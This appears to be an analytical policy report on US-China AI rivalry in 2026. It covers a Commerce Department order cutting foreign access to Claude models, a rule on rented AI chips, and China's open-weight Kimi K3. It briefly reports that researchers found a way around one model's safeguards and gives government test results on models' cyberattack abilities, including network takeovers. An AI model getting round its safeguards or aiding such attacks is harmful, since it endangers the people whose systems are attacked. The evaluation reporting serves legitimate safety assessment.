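Research cited by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military researchers linked even AlphaGo's developer to US state power. They would have more reason to make that link for the developer of a model that attacks computer networks than for the developer of one that plays a board game. But the research does not show that Chinese leaders would see a company's refusal of access as an order from Washington. Military researchers look for military uses as part of their job, and the research concerned what a company could build, not whom it chose to serve.

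Who owns a model matters little to a rival assessing what the United States can do. The government can buy what it needs, and Patell and Guest note that it has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI contracts worth up to $200 million. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said Chinese concern arose partly because US AI companies could share customer data with their government or military. A Chinese planner could reasonably prepare for the US government to use Mythos even if Anthropic alone had decided to withhold it from the public.

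To infer American intentions from the restriction, a rival needs evidence that the company and the government share an aim. Anthropic supplied some when it announced Glasswing, writing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is close to Sullivan's language about chips in 2022. The company also said it was discussing Mythos with US officials, and it had publicly supported chip controls. Bloomberg's *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks* reports that in September Yuyuantantian pointed to Anthropic job advertisements that preferred Mandarin or Russian speakers with top-secret clearance.

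Chinese observers had also seen Anthropic fight its own government. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove its limits on military use of Claude. When the company refused, Trump barred it from federal contracts. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* expected idealists like Anthropic to end up "crushed under the wheels of power", which suggests the commentator did not see the company as an arm of the state.

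Chinese officials may also judge American companies by how their own country works. China's government blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus and told local companies that they needed approval to accept American investment. ChinaTalk expects a Chinese version of Glasswing to come from the state, with ministries and state-owned companies getting access first. An official used to that system could easily assume that Anthropic needed government permission for Glasswing.

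Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models. The need for a formal order suggests that the government had not been dictating the company's access decisions before then. The order also gave Chinese officials a reason to think the government could overrule Anthropic's future decisions.

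## The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Claude

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In April Anthropic had itself decided who could use its best model, but now it needed the government's permission. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so most of the foreign customers who lost access were in countries friendly to the United States.

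### Eighteen days

The order reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 pm in Washington. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

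Over the next few days Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and on Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

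| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public, where Anthropic offers its products | Vetted security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce issued its order and Anthropic shut down both models | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations | No customers | Listed US organisations, including their foreign employees |
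| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | The public again, from 1 July | Listed US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

From 26 June a French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while the French government's security staff could not. Foreign partners may have waited longer than the table suggests. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. The government may therefore have kept some influence over foreign access after the formal control ended. Anthropic announced the next day that it had restored both models, but did not say which foreign partners had regained access to Mythos 5.

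### How using a model can count as an export

US export regulations cover "technology" as well as goods. The term includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company that reveals such information to a foreigner has "released" it, and the deemed-export rule treats a release inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A chipmaker may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer in its California office can read certain designs. (The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.)

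The Commerce Department applied this reasoning to Claude. If the model is controlled technology, and letting someone use it over the internet releases it, then serving a customer in London is an export to Britain. Letting a British researcher use it at Anthropic's office in San Francisco is a deemed export to Britain, which is why the order covered foreign employees. The order took effect immediately because it was an "is-informed" letter, sent to one company, rather than a published rule. The order that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales took the same form.

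Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions several steps in this argument. BIS had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use fell outside its controls, and those opinions were still on its website. If a model is technology, the department should also be able to name the controlled item that the model helps someone develop, produce or use, but it named none in the letter.

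Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what else the department might have controlled. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude, so a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary foreign users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The department could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as those that would help a cyberattack, are controlled technology. It would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers, because otherwise it would have no reason to cut off every foreign user. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted BIS already had that power.

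Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for citing that risk to restrict every foreigner in the world.

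CoCom restricted machines and blueprints during the Cold War. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the June order restricted a running service, which a supplier can withdraw from all its customers at once. A government that cuts off jets or chips can stop only future deliveries and support.

### Why the government acted

Officials began to consider action after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that less capable models already on sale could produce the same results. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

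Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains how Anthropic and the government could accept the same facts and still disagree. Anthropic asked whether its model gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. The government may have asked only whether the model had a dangerous ability, reasoning that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Nearly every frontier model would fail that test, so a foreign customer who thought the government was using it should expect more orders like this one.

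Another explanation, reported by Semafor, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that the report had a single source and that Anthropic said the government never raised the matter. Other articles, including The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*, repeated the story without adding a second source. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. But he had to cite such a risk to use one of his two legal powers, so the letter is weak evidence that anything specific had happened.

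The government was on bad terms with Anthropic, which had refused to remove its limits on military use of Claude. Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer rather than to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, whom the administration had attacked.

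However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If officials had only wanted to punish the company, they could have objected then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, although only Anthropic received an order. The most plausible account is that Amazon's report raised the alarm and poor relations with Anthropic made officials quicker to use an order.

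### What outsiders could learn from an unpublished letter

The Commerce Department did not publish the June order, but reporters at Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies. News Times (2026), a Nigerian outlet carrying Bloomberg's report, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported the reference to military intelligence. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a type of risk but gave no evidence for it, which is also how Anthropic described the letter.

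On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked for that evidence. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If members of Congress did not know the answers, allied governments were unlikely to learn them from the news.

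Outsiders could see that the US government claimed power over the use of a model, would use this power within hours, and had not exempted its allies. It was unclear to them what would trigger another order, or whether anyone had considered the allies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which might have objected on the allies' behalf, did not have to approve it. The order is therefore weaker evidence of a considered policy towards allies.

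The government told Anthropic only to exclude foreigners, but the company decided that it could not do so without shutting out American users too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a full shutdown may have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The shutdown in the United States is therefore weak evidence of what the government was prepared to sacrifice, though a foreign observer might have concluded that it would deprive its own companies of a leading model to keep it from foreigners.

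### Reactions among allies and in China

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) criticized the United States for treating a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin as equally dangerous. The British government may have seen the order differently.

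The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. He spoke publicly and had a domestic AI industry to promote, but his warning is better evidence of official concern than a magazine article. In the commentary *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The settlement supports his view, because all the commitments that Lutnick listed when he withdrew the order came from Anthropic, whereas a government using Claude to put pressure on its allies would have asked them for something.

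The Canadian evidence is a lawsuit by an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. The customer asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The lawsuit shows that the order disrupted a business, but not what the Canadian government thought.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats announcements by two foreign companies as responses to the order. It reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promised access without borders. Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, so it can only have changed its marketing and perhaps the release date. The advertisements suggest that both companies expected customers to worry about losing access, and later purchases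 would show whether the companies were right. CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic" suppliers.

The order gave Chinese officials only weak evidence of containment, though some American commentators saw it as part of the rivalry with China. Claude was already unavailable in China, and the order treated Chinese users no worse than British ones. Chinese officials could learn more from it about how the United States treated its friends, and they might reasonably have expected some of those friends to become more interested in Chinese models.

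### Woodward and Rogoyski's case for hedging

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that allies learned in June that the United States can revoke their access to its best models. They think this matters because such models are becoming part of cyber defence. Attackers can still use ordinary commercial accounts or openly published models, so a country that loses access may face AI-assisted attacks without equally good tools.

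Woodward and Rogoyski compare Claude with the Global Positioning System (GPS). For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and when it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington, while Russia and China developed theirs. The possibility of being cut off was enough to prompt this response. They think AI access is even harder to guarantee, because private companies control the models and owe duties to shareholders as well as to their own government.

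But they do not think most countries can build an AI equivalent of Galileo. Citing Epoch AI, they report that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much.

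Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection. A government could maintain domestic data centres to run trained models for its most sensitive work, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller states could share facilities. Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep a local copy of an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly practise switching to it. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn governments not to neglect ordinary security, because most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords.

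### What the quick reversal changes

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the brief shutdown was an aberration, because governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have demonstrated it. They cite the new arrangements for official review of models before release. The legal history also supports their view. Before June, a foreign customer could read BIS's opinions and conclude that the bureau had no power over remote use. Even one short shutdown should greatly raise that customer's estimate of the risk. The reversal is a reason to expect any further shutdown to be short, but not to rule one out.

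The episode is much weaker evidence of how harmful a shutdown would be. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped midway. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it yet, and those who did could return to an older Claude model. A shutdown that included the older models, or lasted a year, would hurt more.

Suppose a German company thinks there is a 20% chance each year of another 18-day shutdown. It would expect to lose 3.6 days of access a year, or about 1%, which would hardly justify building a data centre. A shutdown could do more harm to the people who defend Germany's power grid, because the US government is most likely to restrict a model when it believes attackers can misuse it, and that may be when foreign defenders need the model most. The case for hedging against shutdowns is therefore strong for a few critical services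 but fairly weak for ordinary businesses.

Countries that hedge can still end up dependent on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A German data centre full of Nvidia chips would still depend on the United States for replacements, but it could keep running during an 18-day dispute because its operators would not need Nvidia's permission each time they used the chips.

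American developers also need their foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might damage confidence in the whole US AI industry. American commercial interests therefore give allies some protection, but did not prevent the order.

### No guarantee against another order

Allies would have stronger protection if the United States publicly committed to consulting them before restricting a model. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he instead reserved the right to impose it again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice or appeal. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It also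 offered US officials early access to its strongest models. Foreign customers received no comparable promise in the settlement.

Even after the reversal, Woodward and Rogoyski said that allies should seek guarantees, among other things. They wanted the United States to publish its criteria, consult allies in advance, exempt their essential defenders and provide remedies for those who lost access. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States did not yet have a trusted process even for evaluating a model's risks.

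President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But in July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. Foreign customers could reasonably conclude that their access depended on whether an American developer cooperated with a process in which the customers had no say.

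## The US rule of November 2026 on rented AI chips

In November 2026 other US departments used the Commerce Department to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The chips were a bigger target than Claude, which Commerce had restricted in June without having other departments review its order. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the chip rule on 16 November, two days before President Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet President Xi. BIS also announced that other parts of the government had written the rule, so Chinese leaders had to judge whose aims were behind it.

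### What the rule requires

The main new control is on renting computing power to companies from China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, and to any company whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide such customers with a "significant" volume of computing power.

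BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The licence requirement starts above 12 million, or about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 330 of the faster B200s would reach the same threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that run as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing the work among connected sites.

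BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products for online shoppers and posts for social media users. It will judge other applications case by case, whereas under the October 2022 rules it normally refused licences for advanced chips.

A second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. The exemption does not cover the first control, so an American company in Malaysia would still need a licence before bringing in 1,000 H200s to rent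 to Alibaba.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in many countries to have advanced processors made in foreign factories without a licence. This could prevent a repeat of Huawei's purchases from TSMC through shell companies, but it affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel could see this as a downgrade, although the drafters relied on existing country groups and may not have had Israel in mind.

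Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The 90 days allowed to data centres that already serve Chinese companies end on 17 February 2027. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the rule.

### Military reasons and a broad target

BIS gave military and intelligence reasons for the rule, saying that advanced AI could help restricted countries develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. But it also wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability" of companies from those countries to train advanced models on American chips, and it did not limit this aim to companies with military ties. A Chinese reader could reasonably take that sentence as an admission of a broader purpose, much like Raimondo's warning to Nvidia in 2023.

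The exemption for recommender systems is evidence against the broadest containment reading, that the US wants to hold back China's whole economy. Recommending products and videos is a large part of what Alibaba and ByteDance do, so a government with that aim would have little reason to exempt it. The exemption may be hard to police, however, because the same chips can also train language models.

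Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the exemption for American companies showed the United States was pursuing commercial interests and technological dominance as well as security. But a government concerned only about security might have written the same exemption, because BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one.

BIS also claims that many of the rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023 it had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and it now says this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly say so. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, according to WilmerHale. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up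 to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said the department's lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that it lacked that authority.

The claim that the rentals had always been illegal could still help the United States in its dealings with China. Under the 2025 truce, the United States was to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials could say they were only enforcing an old restriction. Chinese officials had little reason to accept this, since the rule establishes "new restrictions" according to its own summary.

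### Why the rule came that week

The rule followed two setbacks for opponents of chip controls. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and their leaders were expected to press for stricter controls. Since late October the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also drawn attention to Megaspeed, because the businesswoman in the reports was a former executive there. Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

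Megaspeed denies that it diverted chips to China, and China denies that the company's former executive was its spy. Neither allegation has been proven, but they still affected policy. Huang's resignation on 12 November removed the industry's best-known opponent of controls on sales to China, and Fedasiuk thinks the affair emboldened several departments to limit China's access to American technology. The scandal probably hastened the rule more than it caused it, since Reuters reported on the day Huang resigned that Chinese AI companies were already hurrying to book foreign computing capacity before a rule arrived.

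The week before the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by Commerce's delays in restricting certain Nvidia exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also faced criticism in Congress, where Senator Maria Cantwell accused his department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. BIS then said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

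The press release makes it less likely that the Americans staged the quarrel so that Trump could restrict China while appearing friendly, as a Chinese official might suspect. The release embarrassed the department that has to enforce the rule, and it might help a company challenge the rule in court. Officials staging a quarrel could have leaked hints to a newspaper instead, with much less embarrassment and legal risk.

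Trump's statements were much milder than the rule. On the day it appeared, reporters asked him about divisions in his administration over how hard to press China. He replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. CNA also cites American reports that he had postponed tougher chip limits. Later that month he lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, and Huang returned.

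Trump also told Fox News that the United States might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would roughly continue his existing policy, which lets China buy a good chip after the United States has a much better one. When he approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, the B200 was about 2.3 times as fast. If the speed of Nvidia's leading chips keeps doubling every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, its best chip in two or three years will be about 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast as Blackwell.

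Trump's lobbying for Huang is better evidence of his aims than the Blackwell remark. He defended a man at the centre of a spying scandal shortly after an election defeat, and his lobbying restored an influential advocate of chip sales to China. A president determined to contain China would be unlikely to do that, though Trump may only have wanted to protect Nvidia or a friend.

### Discounting for a divided government

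In the first example of Bayes' rule, a broad chip ban raised a rival's belief in containment from 50% to 75%. That calculation assumed that the ban reflected the sender's aim. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that the November rule came from pressures unrelated to Trump's aim, such as the election and the rivalry between departments. Suppose also that these pressures would produce a rule with probability 0.6 whether or not he wanted containment. In the remaining 40% of cases his aim decides the matter, and the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 apply:

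P(rule | containment) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

P(rule | another aim) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48

The rival's estimate then rises from 50% to only 60% (0.72 ÷ 1.20).

The 60% chance of outside pressure may be too high. If Trump could postpone tougher limits, he could probably have stopped this rule too, or at least delayed it until he left Shenzhen. An observer who puts the chance of outside pressure at 30% should raise a 50% belief in containment to about 68%.

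A rival also needs to predict what the United States will do next, and a divided government is less reassuring on that question. If officials who favour tighter controls can get a rule issued days before a summit, they may well do so again, particularly after the new Congress meets in January. A Chinese planner could therefore believe that Trump wants good relations and still expect more restrictions. Trump's promises would also be less credible, because a president can keep a promise only to the extent that he controls the departments that have to carry it out.

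### Protest in Beijing, an embrace in Shenzhen

On 17 November two Chinese ministries condemned the rule. The foreign ministry called it economic coercion and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry responded more cautiously, asking for consultation and saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). By making the threat conditional and not specifying the measures, the ministry gave the United States time to soften the rule and made it easier for China to do nothing.

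The next day Xi met Trump at the airport and embraced him. According to CNA, Xi had not personally welcomed any other leader at an airport since taking office in 2013. But Trump had greeted Xi on his arrival in Washington in September, and the economist Guo Shan called Xi's welcome "just a reciprocal move". Xi had probably decided before the rule came out to return the courtesy, but he could still have sent someone else.

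When Trump met Xi on 19 November, he sat with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's account of the talks did not mention chips. Xi said only that the two countries should constructively manage disagreements they could not yet resolve.

Several analysts thought Chinese leaders blamed factions in Washington for the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. James Chen, of Tamkang University in Taiwan, thought the dispute looked more like a power struggle inside the US government than a confrontation between the two countries. Both were judging from outside China's government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its commerce ministry, said China recognised that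 American agencies had "different practices" and was showing "some patience", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Chinese officials would have reason to blame factions even if they suspected that Trump himself was responsible, because blaming factions lets them keep negotiating with him without seeming to accept the restriction. It is also compatible with seeing the restriction as containment. Chen Hong told Global Times that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving a policy of technological containment, which implies that the officials who won those struggles want containment. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but warned that no summit would change the American choice to compete with China.

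The commerce ministry spoke more bluntly in public after the summit. On 1 December it said the United States had introduced the rule "in an attempt to suppress China's artificial intelligence development", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. This official statement matches the containment reading, but the ministry was responding to a new American warning about doing business in China, so it had every reason to list its grievances in the strongest terms.

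### Pressure on Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian governments had begun checking AI hardware more closely before the rule appeared. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Singapore had also increased its scrutiny of shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. News that a rule was coming may have encouraged these steps. Malaysia may have hoped to show that its own checks made an American licence requirement unnecessary. It may equally have wanted to know how much electricity foreign tenants were using.

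The rule gives these governments more reason to cooperate with the United States, even if they doubt its motives. BIS said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might restrict imports from them, tighten chip licensing or lower their status under US export rules. Further cooperation from Malaysia or Singapore would therefore be weak evidence that they believed the military explanation.

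They also have grounds for complaint. A Malaysian data centre company now needs a licence for advanced chips that an American competitor in the same industrial park can import without one. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had already stopped supplying about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data centre operators to get more than half their business from non-Chinese customers. A local operator that had relied on Chinese tenants could lose both its customers and its chip supply, while its American competitor gained market share.

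### Minerals, robots and the January deadline

On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end within days, so China could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. On the same day, or soon after, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

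This restraint fits the view that Chinese leaders blamed factions, but they had other reasons to wait. Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou said China's response would depend on the rule's effect on Chinese companies, which nobody could measure within a week. The damage will depend on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting foreign data centres, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

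The truce looked weaker by the end of the month. The United States announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, a level consistent with its earlier agreement with China, and warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November China introduced export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. Hours later three US departments published the warning about doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The robot controls may have been the countermeasures China had threatened over rented chips, but the tariff announcement was more recent, and the controls applied to every country.

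Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects China to retaliate more readily over chipmaking machines. He called the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict sales of such machines to China, "a pretty big red line". His view fits China's conduct since 2022, because a country seeking self-reliance can replace rented chips more easily if it can still buy the machines to make its own.

Talks on AI safety have progressed less than the summit's friendly language might suggest. The United States proposed an AI "notification mechanism" in September, but by 17 November officials had not yet held their expected first dialogue, according to The Business Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. In Shenzhen both leaders pledged more cooperation on AI, according to China's account, and Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Trump told Fox News that he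 and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but told Asia-Pacific leaders the same week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant he would accept a bilateral arrangement but not an international one. Guo Shan thought the Nvidia scandal had made talks less likely, because Chinese officials could see the infighting and "don't really know who they can talk to".

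Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, nine days before BIS stops taking comments on the rule and more than five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Unless the two governments extend the truce, China will have to decide whether to resume its mineral and rare-earth restrictions before it knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule.

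## China's open-weight models

The November rule on rented chips threatens Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that trains its models on rented computing power and prefers foreign data centres. Four months earlier, Moonshot had let anyone download its strongest model, Kimi K3. China is usually the buyer in disputes over AI technology, but here a Chinese company was the supplier, and foreign governments had to work out why it was giving the model away and whether the Chinese state was involved in the decision.

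### A grant that nobody can take back

A developer releases a model's weights by putting files online, where anyone can copy them and train the model further for their own purposes. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that copies survive elsewhere even if the developer later deletes the files.

| | Chip sale | Online access to a model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
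| Can the supplier choose who gets it? | Yes, though buyers may resell | Yes, though users may hide where they are | No |
| Can the supplier stop its use later? | Rarely, but it can refuse support and newer chips | Yes, at once | No, but it can keep its next model private |
| What else does the recipient need? | Electricity and a data centre | An internet connection | Chips that can run the model |

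Getting enough chips is a serious obstacle to running a model as large as K3. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Just holding them in memory would take eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A country that cannot get such chips has to use K3 through someone else's data centre, so American export controls still affect who benefits from China's release of the model.

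In Quek's terms, a release is a sunk cost, because the company gives up exclusive use of the model whatever it does afterwards. It doesn't tie the company's hands, since publishing one model doesn't commit it to publishing the next. It also reveals little about which countries China favours, because American companies can download the files too. But it is unusually good evidence of capability, because any well-equipped laboratory can test K3 for itself. Outsiders had to judge Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's claims and a few official tests.

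### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had too little computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). It published the weights on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). The release included a technical report and some of the software Moonshot uses to run large models efficiently (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Moonshot kept back its complete training data and parts of its training process, so others could use K3 but not easily rebuild it.

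K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at the time. The testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026).

Kimi K3's cyber abilities were much further behind. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before Moonshot published the weights and reported the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

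| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
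| Complete takeovers of that network | 1 in 10 attempts | – | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The gap is too large to be bad luck, because a model that could take over the network 60% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. But K3 averaged one step more than Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April tests. If the conditions were comparable, an open-weight model in July had roughly reached the level that only Mythos Preview exceeded in April.

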